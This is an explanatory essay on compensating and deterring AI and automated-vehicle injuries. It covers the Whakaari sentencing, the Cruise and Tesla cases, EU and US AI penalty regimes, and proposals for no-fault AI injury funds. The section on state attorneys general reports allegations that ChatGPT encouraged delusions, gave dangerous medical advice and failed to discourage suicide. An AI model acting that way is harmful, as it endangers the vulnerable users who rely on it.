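Whakaari, also called White Island, is an active volcano off the North Island. It erupted on 9 December 2019 with 47 tourists and guides on the crater floor, killing 22 of them and injuring the other 25, most of them seriously.

WorkSafe charged 13 parties: ten organisations and the three brothers who directed the company that licensed tours of the island. Seven organisations were at first convicted, six of them after pleading guilty. Judges dismissed the charges against the brothers, the national emergency agency and two firms that helped to arrange tours. Thomas (2024), in *WorkSafe New Zealand v Whakaari Management Limited*, sentenced five of the companies together:

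| Company | Role | Fine | Reparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whakaari Management | Licensed tours of the island | $1,045,000 (later quashed) | $4,880,000 (later quashed) |
| White Island Tours | Boat tours; 42 staff and customers there | $517,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Volcanic Air Safaris | Helicopter tours; 5 staff and customers there | $468,750 | $330,000 |
| Aerius | Helicopter tours; nobody there | $290,000 | None |
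| Kahu | Helicopter tours; nobody there | $196,000 | None |

Two of these companies had nobody on the island that day. The judge could fine them because the offence was exposing people to the risk, whether or not anyone was hurt. A damages suit can't hold a company to account for the risk alone, because it needs an injured plaintiff.

Thomas called reparation in such a case "no more than token recognition" of the harm. He did not consider other losses, such as earnings, because the awards for emotional harm would already stretch the companies' resources.

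His judgment also describes a warning the companies missed. In April 2016 the volcano had erupted in a similar way, at night, when nobody was there. Thomas thought every company should have stopped and reconsidered the risk, but the tours continued. The companies had less excuse than airlines that did not learn from near misses with no obvious sign of danger.

The regulator had failed too. White Island Tours had passed safety audits by contractors working for WorkSafe, and the judge found it astonishing that these audits did not cover volcanic risk. An independent review of WorkSafe's role reported in 2021, but WorkSafe also decided whom to prosecute.

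In February 2025 the High Court of New Zealand quashed Whakaari Management's conviction in *Whakaari Management Ltd v WorkSafe New Zealand* (2025). The duty at issue falls on whoever "manages or controls" a workplace, and the judge held that a company does not do that merely by charging others for access to its land. The judge also thought the company had reasonably relied on the government agencies responsible for the volcano's hazards. The company no longer owed its $4.88 million in reparation, nearly half of the $10.2 million the victims were due. NBR's *Whakaari/White Island owners cleared, off the hook for $5.9m* reports that the owners could now choose whether to pay the victims anything.

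The remaining $5.33 million comes to an average of about $113,000 for each of the 47 people killed or hurt. The appeal reduced what victims received, although the harm they had suffered was the same. Some victims used American courts, where New Zealand's bar on suing does not apply, to sue the cruise line that had sold them the tour.

The prosecution also seems to have deterred people it was not aimed at. Herenga ā Nuku, the government agency for outdoor access, says some landowners who misunderstood the 2015 Act had illegally blocked public access, and this appeared to get worse after Whakaari Management's conviction.

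### Do inspections and fines prevent injuries?

Neither disaster can show whether penalties make companies safer in general, because nobody knows how many explosions a credible threat of prosecution has prevented. The best evidence comes from ordinary American workplaces.

California's safety regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. In a 2012 paper in *Science*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but were not chosen. Injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales. Random selection makes this much stronger evidence than the road studies, because inspectors normally go where accidents have already happened.

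But inspectors point out dangers and order repairs as well as imposing fines, so the study does not show how much the fines contributed. A 2016 review of research on safety enforcement by Emile Tompa and colleagues found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. Part of that difference may arise because an inspector who imposes a penalty has usually found something that needed fixing. The review found weaker and more mixed evidence that the general threat of inspection makes companies safer before anyone visits them.

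Publicity can spread the effect to other companies. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces whose penalties reached a cutoff, generally $40,000. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson compared what happened around workplaces just above and just below the cutoff, which should otherwise have been much alike. He found that after a press release, nearby workplaces in the same industry broke fewer rules and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

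These results should carry over to AI only in part. An inspector can see on a visit that a saw has no guard, but to find out that a triage tool misses sepsis in a certain kind of patient, a regulator would need logs, test results and staff who understand them. Publicity might work better on a vendor of hospital software, whose few hundred hospital customers would notice a finding against it, than on a famous AI developer that is in the news every day.

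### Penalties for AI companies

At present, public criticism of AI companies seldom leads to a remedy. *What Comes After Harm* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,060 incidents in a public database of AI harms. In 51 per cent, the responsible party had made some kind of statement. Only 15 per cent led to any remedy, and 6 per cent mentioned compensation. A language model classified the incidents, and its labels for the responses matched human coders' labels 87 per cent of the time. The database relies on news reports, so it misses private settlements. Even if the true share with compensation were three times as high, most incidents would still have ended without any.

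Europe has the largest penalties. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that uses a banned form of AI can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit is €15 million or 3 per cent for most other breaches and for makers of general-purpose models. Emergency triage tools count as high-risk, so the vendor in the teacher's case would have to test and document its product. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those duties until December 2027 at the latest for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others. Each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined, so a public hospital might face no fine.

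The teacher, like anyone who suspects a breach, can complain to a national regulator, but she cannot make it investigate or impose a fine. Only the Commission can fine the maker of a general-purpose model. Other companies that build on the model have a formal right to complain to the Commission, but patients do not. Consumer organisations can also bring collective actions over breaches of the Act.

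American state penalties are much smaller. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The attorney general decides whether to seek them. Injured people cannot sue under either law.

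California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A tool that injures patients one at a time in different hospitals would not qualify, however many it injured. The teacher's case would therefore have to fall under an older law. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require independent audits of the largest developers, and OpenAI supports that requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Audits could reveal breaches that regulators would otherwise miss.

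Pike River shows the risk in giving officials sole control over penalties. Osborne and Rockhouse could at least ask a court to review the state's decision to drop its case, although it took them four years. American courts very rarely review an attorney general's decision not to sue. An AI law could reduce this risk by requiring the regulator to give victims written reasons when it closes a case, and by banning any deal that exchanges payment for silence about what happened.

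### The attorneys general against OpenAI

American officials have so far applied pressure mostly through older laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general did so on 14 October. They mainly allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

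Attorneys general usually bring such cases under consumer-protection statutes. Unlike the plaintiff in a private suit, the state can win by proving that a company misled the public, without proving that the chatbot caused a particular death. Penalties apply to each violation, often at several thousand dollars each, so the total can far exceed the limits in the new AI laws. At $5,000 for each of 100,000 misled users, for example, the total would be $500 million.

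Judges seldom go that far. In 2011 a South Carolina judge ordered the drug company Janssen to pay $327 million over its marketing of an antipsychotic, counting each of thousands of sample boxes and letters to doctors as a separate violation. The state's supreme court later cut the sum by more than half.

Penalties usually go to the state, not to the people who were hurt. A settlement can set aside money for them, but this is up to the attorney general. In a split system this would matter less, because a fund would already have paid them. California also comes close to New Zealand's ban on insurance by barring insurers from covering penalties that the attorney general wins in suits over unfair competition or false advertising.

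### Where people put the blame

If lawsuits remain the main route, jurors will have to divide responsibility for harm that an AI system helped to cause. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how jurors might do this by giving 199 Americans, recruited online, two each of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of data. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system itself. They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and divided fault again among the other three.

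In the first round, 36 per cent of participants gave some of the blame to the AI. When they had to reassign that blame, they moved some of it to the victim or the user, rather than all of it to the company, in 27 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on how the researchers counted.

That could reduce what victims recover. Suppose a juror assigns 10 per cent of the blame for a $100,000 loss to the victim, 20 to the user, 40 to the company and 30 to the AI. If the AI's share all went to the company, the victim could recover $90,000. If the juror splits it evenly among the other three, the victim's share rises to 20 per cent and she can recover at most $80,000. In the few states where any fault by the victim defeats the claim, a juror who at first assigned her no blame could leave her with no money by giving her part of the AI's share.

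In a third round, some participants also learned how a legal threshold would affect the payout, for instance that a victim with half the fault would get nothing. Knowing this rarely moved their answers across the threshold, and those who did change their minds gave reasons other than the rule. The researchers suggest letting victims collect the full award from any company or user that handled generative AI carelessly, leaving the defendants to divide the cost among themselves. The EU's new product liability directive already does this for companies that are liable for the same defect.

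The experiment is a rough guide to real trials. Real jurors hear evidence for days and argue with each other, while these participants read short descriptions and decided alone. None of the cases was about a hospital, and the researchers wrote them so that the expected shares fell close to the legal thresholds.

A no-fault fund would protect the victim from this problem, since her payment would not depend on anyone's share of the blame, but it would not protect the user. If people move blame from the machine to whoever was nearest to it, the nurse who followed the ranking could face a complaint and a disciplinary hearing while the companies that built and updated the tool face no consequences. New Zealand's system would make this more likely, because its health commissioner and disciplinary tribunal deal with people who treat patients, not people who write software.

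### How large would a fine have to be?

A company that weighs only costs will take a precaution if the precaution costs less than the penalty it expects to avoid. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If a regulator catches one breach in ten, the fine has to be about ten times the harm to deter as well as full liability would.

The vendor from the earlier example could spend $400,000 a year on a second check that prevents two injuries, each costing the victim $1 million. Under a no-fault fund with equal levies, the check saves this vendor $40,000 a year, so it has a financial reason to add the check only if the expected fines for omitting it exceed $360,000 a year. Suppose omitting the check is a breach, and a regulator has a one-in-four chance each year of catching it. A $1 million fine would add only $250,000 to the vendor's expected annual costs,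 so the vendor would still save money by leaving the check out. A $1.5 million fine would add $375,000, which is just enough.

California's maximum penalty of $1 million is therefore too low to secure even a modest, easily described precaution from a single vendor, and the companies it covers are far larger. It is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, the smallest the penalty applies to, and 0.005 per cent for one with revenue of $20 billion. The US Department of Transportation values the prevention of one death at more than $13 million when it decides whether a safety rule is worth its cost. California's maximum is less than a tenth of that, although the law concerns incidents that could hurt more than 50 people. Penalties for several violations could add up, but the prosecutor would still need to find the violations.

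The EU's limit of 3 per cent would allow a $600 million fine on the larger company, enough to influence its decisions even if the chance of paying it is small. But this is the most the Act allows, typical fines may be lower, and the Commission has only been able to fine makers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

A start-up that sells one triage tool, by contrast, could injure many people and then, like Pike River Coal, have no money left to pay. Raising fines or banning insurance would do little to change its incentives, because it cannot lose more than it has. Regulators would have to rely on measures that work before anyone is hurt, such as licences, inspections and personal duties on directors like the one that led to Gibson's conviction.

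## Where has the split already been tried for automated vehicles?

Great Britain has written much of the split into law for self-driving cars. Under two Acts of Parliament, the car's insurer pays the victim, inspectors look for the cause without assigning blame, and ministers can punish the company behind the driving system. Most of this has not yet been put into practice. The insurance rule has been in force since 2021, but in May 2026 there were still no cars it applied to. The government expects to bring in the inspectors and most of the penalties in late 2027.

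The United States has far more driverless cars than Britain but no overall plan. Lawsuits, recalls, state permits and safety board investigations run at the same time, and together they have produced a record of real cases that has no equivalent in Britain.

### The insurer pays first

Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, when an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer is liable for any death or injury and for most property damage. The victim does not have to prove carelessness or a software defect. The insurer can refuse to pay an insured person only if that person made prohibited changes to the software or did not install an update they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. It must still pay anyone else the car injures, and can then try to recover the money from the insured person.

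Ordinary compulsory insurance pays people whom a careless driver injures, but not the driver. The 2018 Act makes the insurer pay the insured person in the driving seat as well, unless the accident was wholly due to that person's negligence in letting the car start driving itself at the wrong time.

Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist who loses £400,000, and a court decides that he was a quarter to blame because he had no lights. The insurer pays him £300,000. It can then claim that sum from anyone else who was liable to him, such as the manufacturer. This is called recourse. To recover from the manufacturer, the insurer must prove, as the cyclist would have had to, that the manufacturer was careless or the car was defective. The cyclist does not have to wait for that claim to be resolved. Unlike New Zealand's scheme, which bars suing, the Act leaves everyone else's liability in place,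 so he may also sue the manufacturer himself.

Recourse puts pressure on the manufacturer only if insurers use it. If an insurer has an even chance of recovering £300,000, each side would spend £150,000 on lawyers and experts, and the loser pays both bills, the insurer would gain £300,000 or lose £300,000, and on average gain nothing. With a smaller claim and the same legal costs, it would expect to lose money. An insurer with many similar crashes could spread the cost of proving the defect across them, so recourse should work better against a recurring fault than against a single error.

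The rule applies only to cars on an official list, and only while they operate in a mode that nobody needs to monitor. That list, the government's *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022), still had no cars on it in May 2026, so no court has had to decide when a car "causes" an accident. For example, if a child runs into the road and the car brakes as fast as any car could, the insurer might argue that the child was the only cause.

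### Sanctions, immunity and inspectors

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals with accountability and learning. The transport secretary may authorise a car that can drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The Act's safety principles must aim for a standard at least as high as careful and competent human drivers achieve. Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for keeping it up to that standard.

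If the car does something that would be a traffic offence for a human driver, the transport secretary can order the company to make changes, fine it, or order it to compensate road users who suffered as a result. The secretary can also restrict or suspend the car's authorisation, immediately in urgent cases. The secretary can act before anyone is hurt. Ministers have yet to set the maximum fine, which they may link to turnover.

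The heaviest penalties are for hiding safety information. A company that gives the government false information, or withholds information it had to provide, commits an offence, and so does a senior manager who consents to it. An individual can go to prison for up to five years, or up to 14 if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a type of crash that later kills or seriously injures someone. Severe penalties are sensible here because regulators depend on the company for most of what they know about its software.

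The Act also protects the "user-in-charge", the person who could take over the controls but is not driving. That person commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light by itself. The protection ends if the car prompts the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. It does not cover parking, unpaid tolls, or offences that concern the driver's own condition, such as being drunk. It applies only to offences and penalty charges, so it doesn't prevent a claim for damages. Even so, it spares the user the kind of punishment that the nurse in the sepsis case might face for the machine's mistake.

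The 2024 Act requires the government to appoint inspectors, whose purpose does not include establishing blame or liability. They can investigate near misses as well as crashes, demand data from companies, and search premises, normally with a warrant. They can also insist on interviewing a witness or suspect before the police do. Their reports may not give an opinion on blame, but may contain findings from which a reader could infer it.

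Two weaknesses stand out. First, Parliament left ministers to decide later whether courts may use the inspectors' reports and evidence, so engineers cannot yet know how far the law will protect what they say. The Act that created England's health investigators, by contrast, settled most of this in detail. Second, the transport secretary appoints the inspectors, authorises the cars and imposes the fines, so an inspector might have to report that the secretary should never have authorised a car. Congress made the NTSB independent because of this kind of conflict. The arrangement can work, since Britain's air, rail and marine accident investigators also sit within the Department for Transport and have good reputations, but it depends on ministers not interfering with the inspectors.

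### What is in force

The table shows the status of each part of the British design, based on the statutes as they stood in June 2026 and the government's published timetable.

| Part of the design | Status |
|---|---|
| Insurer pays first | In force since April 2021 |
| Permits for driverless passenger services | In force since 15 May 2026 |
| Fines for breaking permit conditions | Not in force |
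| Authorisation of cars and sanctions on companies | Not in force |
| Immunity for the user-in-charge | Not in force |
| No-blame inspectors | Not in force |
| Offence of misleading people about what a car can do | Not in force |

The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) gives late 2027 as the date for the remaining provisions. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement of safety principles before the transport secretary can authorise any car. The government consulted on a draft in 2026, and the industry body ITS UK supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles*.

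Until then, companies can run driverless pilots under temporary arrangements. The government must put the car on the 2018 Act's list, and the company must have insurance that covers claims under the insurer-pays-first rule. The company must also report safety incidents, the most urgent within 24 hours. If a pilot car hit a pedestrian, she could claim from the insurer, but no inspector would have the 2024 Act's powers to investigate why it happened.

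London's first robotaxi service does not use even these arrangements. Uber's cars, which run on software from the British company Wayve, have private hire licences, so the law requires a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). By early September 2026 nobody had used the new permits for driverless services. If the human has to watch the road, a crash would fall under ordinary motor law.

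### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars 22 days later. It said that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology and had not told officials about the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown them the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to play the video in meetings with regulators, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards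 regulators.

The other processes took longer:

- Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars in November 2023.
- The woman settled her claim. Press reports in May 2024 put the sum at between $8 million and $12 million.
- The state commission that regulates taxi services agreed a penalty of $112,500 with Cruise in June 2024.
- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that oversees recalls and collects crash reports, imposed a $1.5 million penalty that September because Cruise's reports had left out the dragging.
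- In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000, and the Justice Department agreed to drop the case if the company kept to its terms.

The three penalties add up to about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the lowest figure reported for the settlement. Losing its permits seems to have hurt Cruise far more. The company stopped driverless service across the country, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

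Under Britain's 2018 Act, the woman could have claimed from the taxi's insurer without first working out how much of the harm was the missing driver's fault, because the Act covers accidents that a self-driving car only partly causes. Under the 2024 Act, the people who left out the dragging could have faced prison, but the 14-year maximum would not have applied, since it requires a later crash of the same kind.

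The case is less encouraging for learning. The fullest public account of why the car moved again came from a law firm and an engineering consultancy that Cruise had hired. The NTSB can investigate such crashes but takes on only a few. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the board reported that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety management and the state's weak oversight. Prosecutors charged only the safety driver.

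### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

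McGee settled, and the case against Tesla reached a federal jury in Miami in 2025. The jury put two-thirds of the blame on McGee and one-third on Tesla. It valued the losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and the trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

The lawsuit was slow, but it uncovered evidence. Tesla had said it could not find important data from the crash, but an expert working for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer. If the plaintiffs had not been able to afford that expert, the data might never have come out.

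Public agencies had seen the danger but did little to stop it in time. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and other carmakers prevent drivers from using such systems on roads they were not designed for, but Tesla did not have to comply. NHTSA did not obtain a recall until December 2023, more than four years after Benavides died. The recall covered about two million Teslas and was meant to make Autopilot check more strictly that drivers were paying attention.

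The British design would have added little to the compensation or investigation of this crash, because it covers only cars that nobody needs to monitor. McGee's ordinary insurer would have paid, and he would have had no immunity. Only the offence of misleading drivers about what a car can do would have been relevant, since the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much. The split therefore leaves out driver-assistance systems, which are far more common than full self-driving.

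### California bars Waymo from its freeways

On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from the state's freeways before anyone was hurt. Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into freeway construction zones, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV found "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

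The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped its freeway service everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the affected areas as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It was the second such halt that year. According to Waymo, the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so no victim could have sued over them. In Britain, the transport secretary will be able to impose a similar limit on an authorised car nationwide, because each authorisation specifies where the car may drive itself.

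A quick ban also does harm if the cars are safer than the alternative. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo, analysing more than 270 million of its own driverless miles, found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. If that advantage also holds on freeways, the ban pushes some passengers into more dangerous cars. But Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in late 2025, so most of those miles were probably on city streets and are weak evidence about freeways.

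### A voluntary crash fund

Tracy Pearl, an American law professor, has proposed a compromise between the two countries' approaches. In "Compensation at the Crossroads" (2019), she argued for a fund that would pay people hurt by automated vehicles without requiring them to sue. Participation would be voluntary, and the fund would require manufacturers to share crash data. The data sharing matters most, since Cruise and Tesla each showed how much an investigation can depend on what a company hands over.

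The difficulty is who would choose to take part. People with a strong case and a good lawyer, like the Benavides family, would do better in court. The fund would attract people whose claims were small or hard to prove. Paying them would be worthwhile, but manufacturers would still face the largest lawsuits and might see little reason to join. A company with something to hide would have the best reason to stay out. Companies cannot opt out of a legal duty to report crashes, like the federal one that Cruise broke.

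### Which design does each job better?

For compensation, the British rule is better for most victims of a fully self-driving car, because they can claim from an insurer without proving what went wrong in the software. But it gives some families much less than an American jury would. The Miami jury awarded Benavides's parents $59 million. English law would have given them nothing for their grief, because it compensates parents for bereavement only when the child was under 18.

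Britain has stronger powers than the United States to hold companies accountable, but only the United States has used its powers. American officials suspended Cruise's permits and made it admit a crime, and a jury heard evidence in open court about Tesla's choices. British victims will rarely have a reason to sue the manufacturer once the insurer has paid them, so they will depend on ministers to act. The families of the Pike River miners also depended on the state to act, and it failed them badly.

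Britain's design for learning looks better than the American approach, mainly because inspectors will be able to investigate near misses and compel companies to hand over data. In the American cases, learning relied on a company's own lawyers, a plaintiff's expert and a board that investigates few road crashes. Whether engineers will speak frankly to the British inspectors depends partly on regulations that ministers have yet to make.

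Deterrence is the hardest to compare. In the American cases the threat to a company's permits had the clearest effect, and Britain will also have power over permits. Nobody knows whether British insurers will pursue manufacturers, or how large the fines will be. If insurers do not pursue them, owners of private cars will pay for crashes through their premiums, and the cost will affect the company that wrote the software only if buyers notice it. A robotaxi company that insures its own fleet would pay for its crashes directly.

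The 2018 Act requires the transport secretary to report on how well the insurance rules are working within two years of publishing the first list of self-driving cars.

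## Could a no-fault fund cover AI injuries, and who should pay for it?

A no-fault fund could probably pay for many of the physical injuries that AI causes in hospitals and workplaces, because officials would have to establish only what caused the injury, not whether anyone was careless. It would work badly for suicides after chatbot use, and it is the wrong remedy for a false accusation. AI companies should pay most of the cost through levies that depend partly on the injuries their own systems cause, since equal levies would give each company little financial reason to prevent injuries. One country's fund could not pay for a catastrophe, and it would be hard to collect levies from developers abroad.

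### Five proposals

Scholars mostly propose AI funds because they expect victims like the teacher to lose in court. Their proposals differ in which injuries they cover and who pays.

*The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2021) proposes guarantee schemes for harm caused by AI, like the ones that repay savers when a bank fails. It starts from the rule in most liability law that people answer only for harm they could have foreseen. Some AI errors are hard to foresee. In one experiment, a system learned to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow, and it then mistook huskies in snow for wolves. A scheme would pay when a lawsuit could not succeed because nobody could have foreseen the failure, or when suing would be too complex or expensive. AI companies would have to join their sector's scheme and pay in advance,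 and riskier companies would pay more.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi would also make it harder to find AI companies careless. Under a test named after the American judge Learned Hand, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. This is written P × L > B, where P is the probability of the harm, L is its size and B is the cost of the precaution. Erdélyi and Erdélyi would add the social value of the AI system, U, so that a company is careless only if P × L > B + U. Suppose the vendor of the sepsis tool could spend $400,000 a year on a second check that prevents $2 million of harm. Skipping the check would be careless under Hand's test, but adding U would excuse it if a court valued the tool at $1.6 million a year or more. That seems wrong, because patients would still benefit from the tool with the check in place. U should include only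 the benefits lost by taking the precaution. Otherwise the guarantee scheme would pay for injuries that a company could have prevented cheaply.

Under a design published in 2024, a European fund would compensate victims whether or not anyone could have foreseen the injury. It would cover the financial losses that follow a death, a physical injury or a recognised mental illness caused by a system that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. Victims would not have to prove a defect. The company that puts the system on the market would pay a levy into the fund, or its distributor would if the company is outside the EU. A list of recognised injuries would speed up simple claims, which one official could decide. A panel of three would decide harder ones.

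Tying the fund to the AI Act is practical because the Act already defines which systems are high-risk and will require their makers to report serious incidents. But its categories were designed for regulation, not for deciding who should be compensated. The teacher could claim for a mistake by the hospital's triage tool, while someone who got equally bad advice from a general-purpose chatbot at home probably could not.

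The case for a fund is clearest in health care. Holm and colleagues imagine a junior doctor who follows an AI tool's advice about a patient with chest pain. The tool gives a 76 per cent chance of one condition, but the patient has another, which makes the recommended treatment very risky. The doctor was not careless, since she was following her department's guideline in using the tool and had reason to think it more accurate than the average specialist. The tool may not be defective either. Two tools might each identify 97 per cent of patients with a cancer but miss different people, so a single miss does not make either substandard.

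Holm and colleagues would have officials ask only whether the outcome was unexpected and whether it was harmful. A hospital that buys a tool with 97 per cent accuracy expects it to be wrong about three patients in a hundred, so the rules would have to say that "unexpected" refers to the individual patient. A missed diagnosis is harmful only if earlier treatment would have helped, so officials would still have to decide causation. The argument covers only tools that advise clinicians, not surgical robots or apps that patients use themselves.

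Tran argues in *Who Foots the Bill?* that the state should pay for injuries in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new products on the public under supervision and regulators relax some of the usual rules. Relaxed rules can make carelessness harder to prove, because breaking a safety rule is often good evidence of it. Most sandboxes leave the company liable, and Utah's expressly excludes state liability. Tran thinks a state that designs and supervises a test shares responsibility for the result. Jahangir reports that incidents with AI agents have intensified debate in Europe about who should answer for harm during testing.

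Tran models the scheme on vaccine injury funds, but the comparison is imperfect. Manufacturers, not taxpayers in general, pay for the main American vaccine fund. Congress created that fund when lawsuits were driving vaccine makers out of the market. Tran concedes that liability rules have not yet been shown to impede AI innovation. Public money makes most sense where a regulator waived a rule that would have prevented the injury. If taxpayers covered every injury in a sandbox, companies would have a reason to run their riskiest tests there.

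*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares a fund with lawsuits and with legal immunity in return for audits. Haykel thinks a fund's main advantages are speed and predictable costs, but raises three objections.

One problem is missing data. Insurers can price car accidents because they have records of millions of them, but nobody has such records for AI agents, which people use for tasks as varied as shopping and writing software. Public records of past payments are little help, since Xiao and colleagues found only 65 incidents that led to compensation. AI companies paid in 53 of them, and the amounts usually depended on a company's discretion or on legal negotiation. Haykel suggests that the US government collect incident reports and that funds begin with narrow pilots. A fund could also adjust its levies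 each year to match the claims it receives, but a company that went out of business early would avoid paying its share.

Another is adverse selection, the tendency of low-risk members to leave a voluntary pool. If three companies cause $2 million, $4 million and $9 million of injuries a year and each pays the average, $5 million, the two safer companies would save money by leaving. The most dangerous one would then have to pay for all the injuries it causes or leave too. Compulsory membership solves this, which is why Erdélyi and Erdélyi favour it. Haykel also suggests offering legal immunity to companies that accept audits and join a fund. That could attract safe companies without forcing them to join, but victims would lose the right to sue.

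The remaining objection is moral hazard, and how serious it is depends on how the fund sets its levies.

| Proposal | What it covers | Who pays | Can victims still sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdélyi and Erdélyi | Losses that lawsuits cannot practically reach | AI companies, by sector | Yes, unless they accept an award |
| European design | Death, physical injury and mental illness from high-risk AI | The system's maker or distributor | Yes, for property damage and purely financial losses |
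| Holm and colleagues | Errors by AI that advises clinicians | Makers, the state or both | Perhaps, if a clinician was clearly careless |
| Tran | Injuries linked to supervised tests | The state | Yes |
| Haykel | Harm by AI agents, starting with pilots | Probably the industry | Perhaps, for severe losses |

The debate in Washington is mainly about lawsuits rather than a no-fault fund. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. It remains unsettled whether developers or users would pay.

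### Which injuries could a fund handle?

New Zealand's scheme and the European design would treat five kinds of AI harm very differently:

| Harm | New Zealand's rules | European design |
|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis by a hospital's AI tool | Covered | Covered if the tool is high-risk |
| Injury by a robot | Covered | Covered if the robot's AI is high-risk |
| Suicide after chatbot use | Usually no payment | Probably not covered |
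| False accusation by a chatbot | Not covered | Not covered |
| Theft or misspending by an AI agent | Not covered | Not covered |

New Zealand's no-fault scheme covers treatment injuries only when the patient was seeking or receiving treatment from a registered health professional. A man who asks a chatbot about his chest pain, follows its advice to rest and has a heart attack at home would probably get nothing, because the scheme does not cover ordinary illness.

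For a hospital patient, officials would have to decide whether the tool's mistake delayed treatment and whether the delay caused the injury. Good records can often settle the question about the tool. If the hospital keeps the inputs and software version, an investigator can rerun the case and compare the result with what doctors or other tools would have decided.

The medical question is harder. Suppose 6 in 100 patients like the teacher lose a limb even with prompt antibiotics, and 10 in 100 do after a five-hour delay. The delay then causes four of every ten limb losses among the delayed patients, but nobody can tell which four. As with vaccines, requiring proof that the delay was the likelier cause would leave all ten unpaid, and presuming causation would pay them all. Paying each of them 40 per cent would get the total right but give everyone the wrong amount. A better option, open to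 a fund but not to a court, is to pay all ten in full, charge the vendor for four of them and spread the cost of the other six over all the fund's contributors.

**Robots.** Physical injuries by robots are easier to handle, since everyone can usually see what happened. If a warehouse robot crushes a worker's foot, New Zealand's scheme would pay regardless of why the robot moved, but a fund for AI injuries alone would have to establish the reason. If a human driver's forklift hits one worker and a driverless forklift hits another, only the second worker could claim from the fund. If the driverless forklift's brakes had failed, its maker might argue that AI didn't cause the injury. The fund could avoid many such disputes by covering every injury from a listed type of machine, whatever went wrong inside it. In most rich countries workers' compensation would pay these workers anyway, so the fund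 would matter most to people hurt by robots at home or in the street.

New Zealand's law generally rules out payments for suicide unless it resulted from a mental injury that the scheme already covers, and the scheme does not cover distress from talking to a chatbot. The person's family might not be able to sue either, because the bar on suing can apply even when a covered injury brings no payment. The European design includes mental injury, but the AI Act does not class ordinary chatbots as high-risk.

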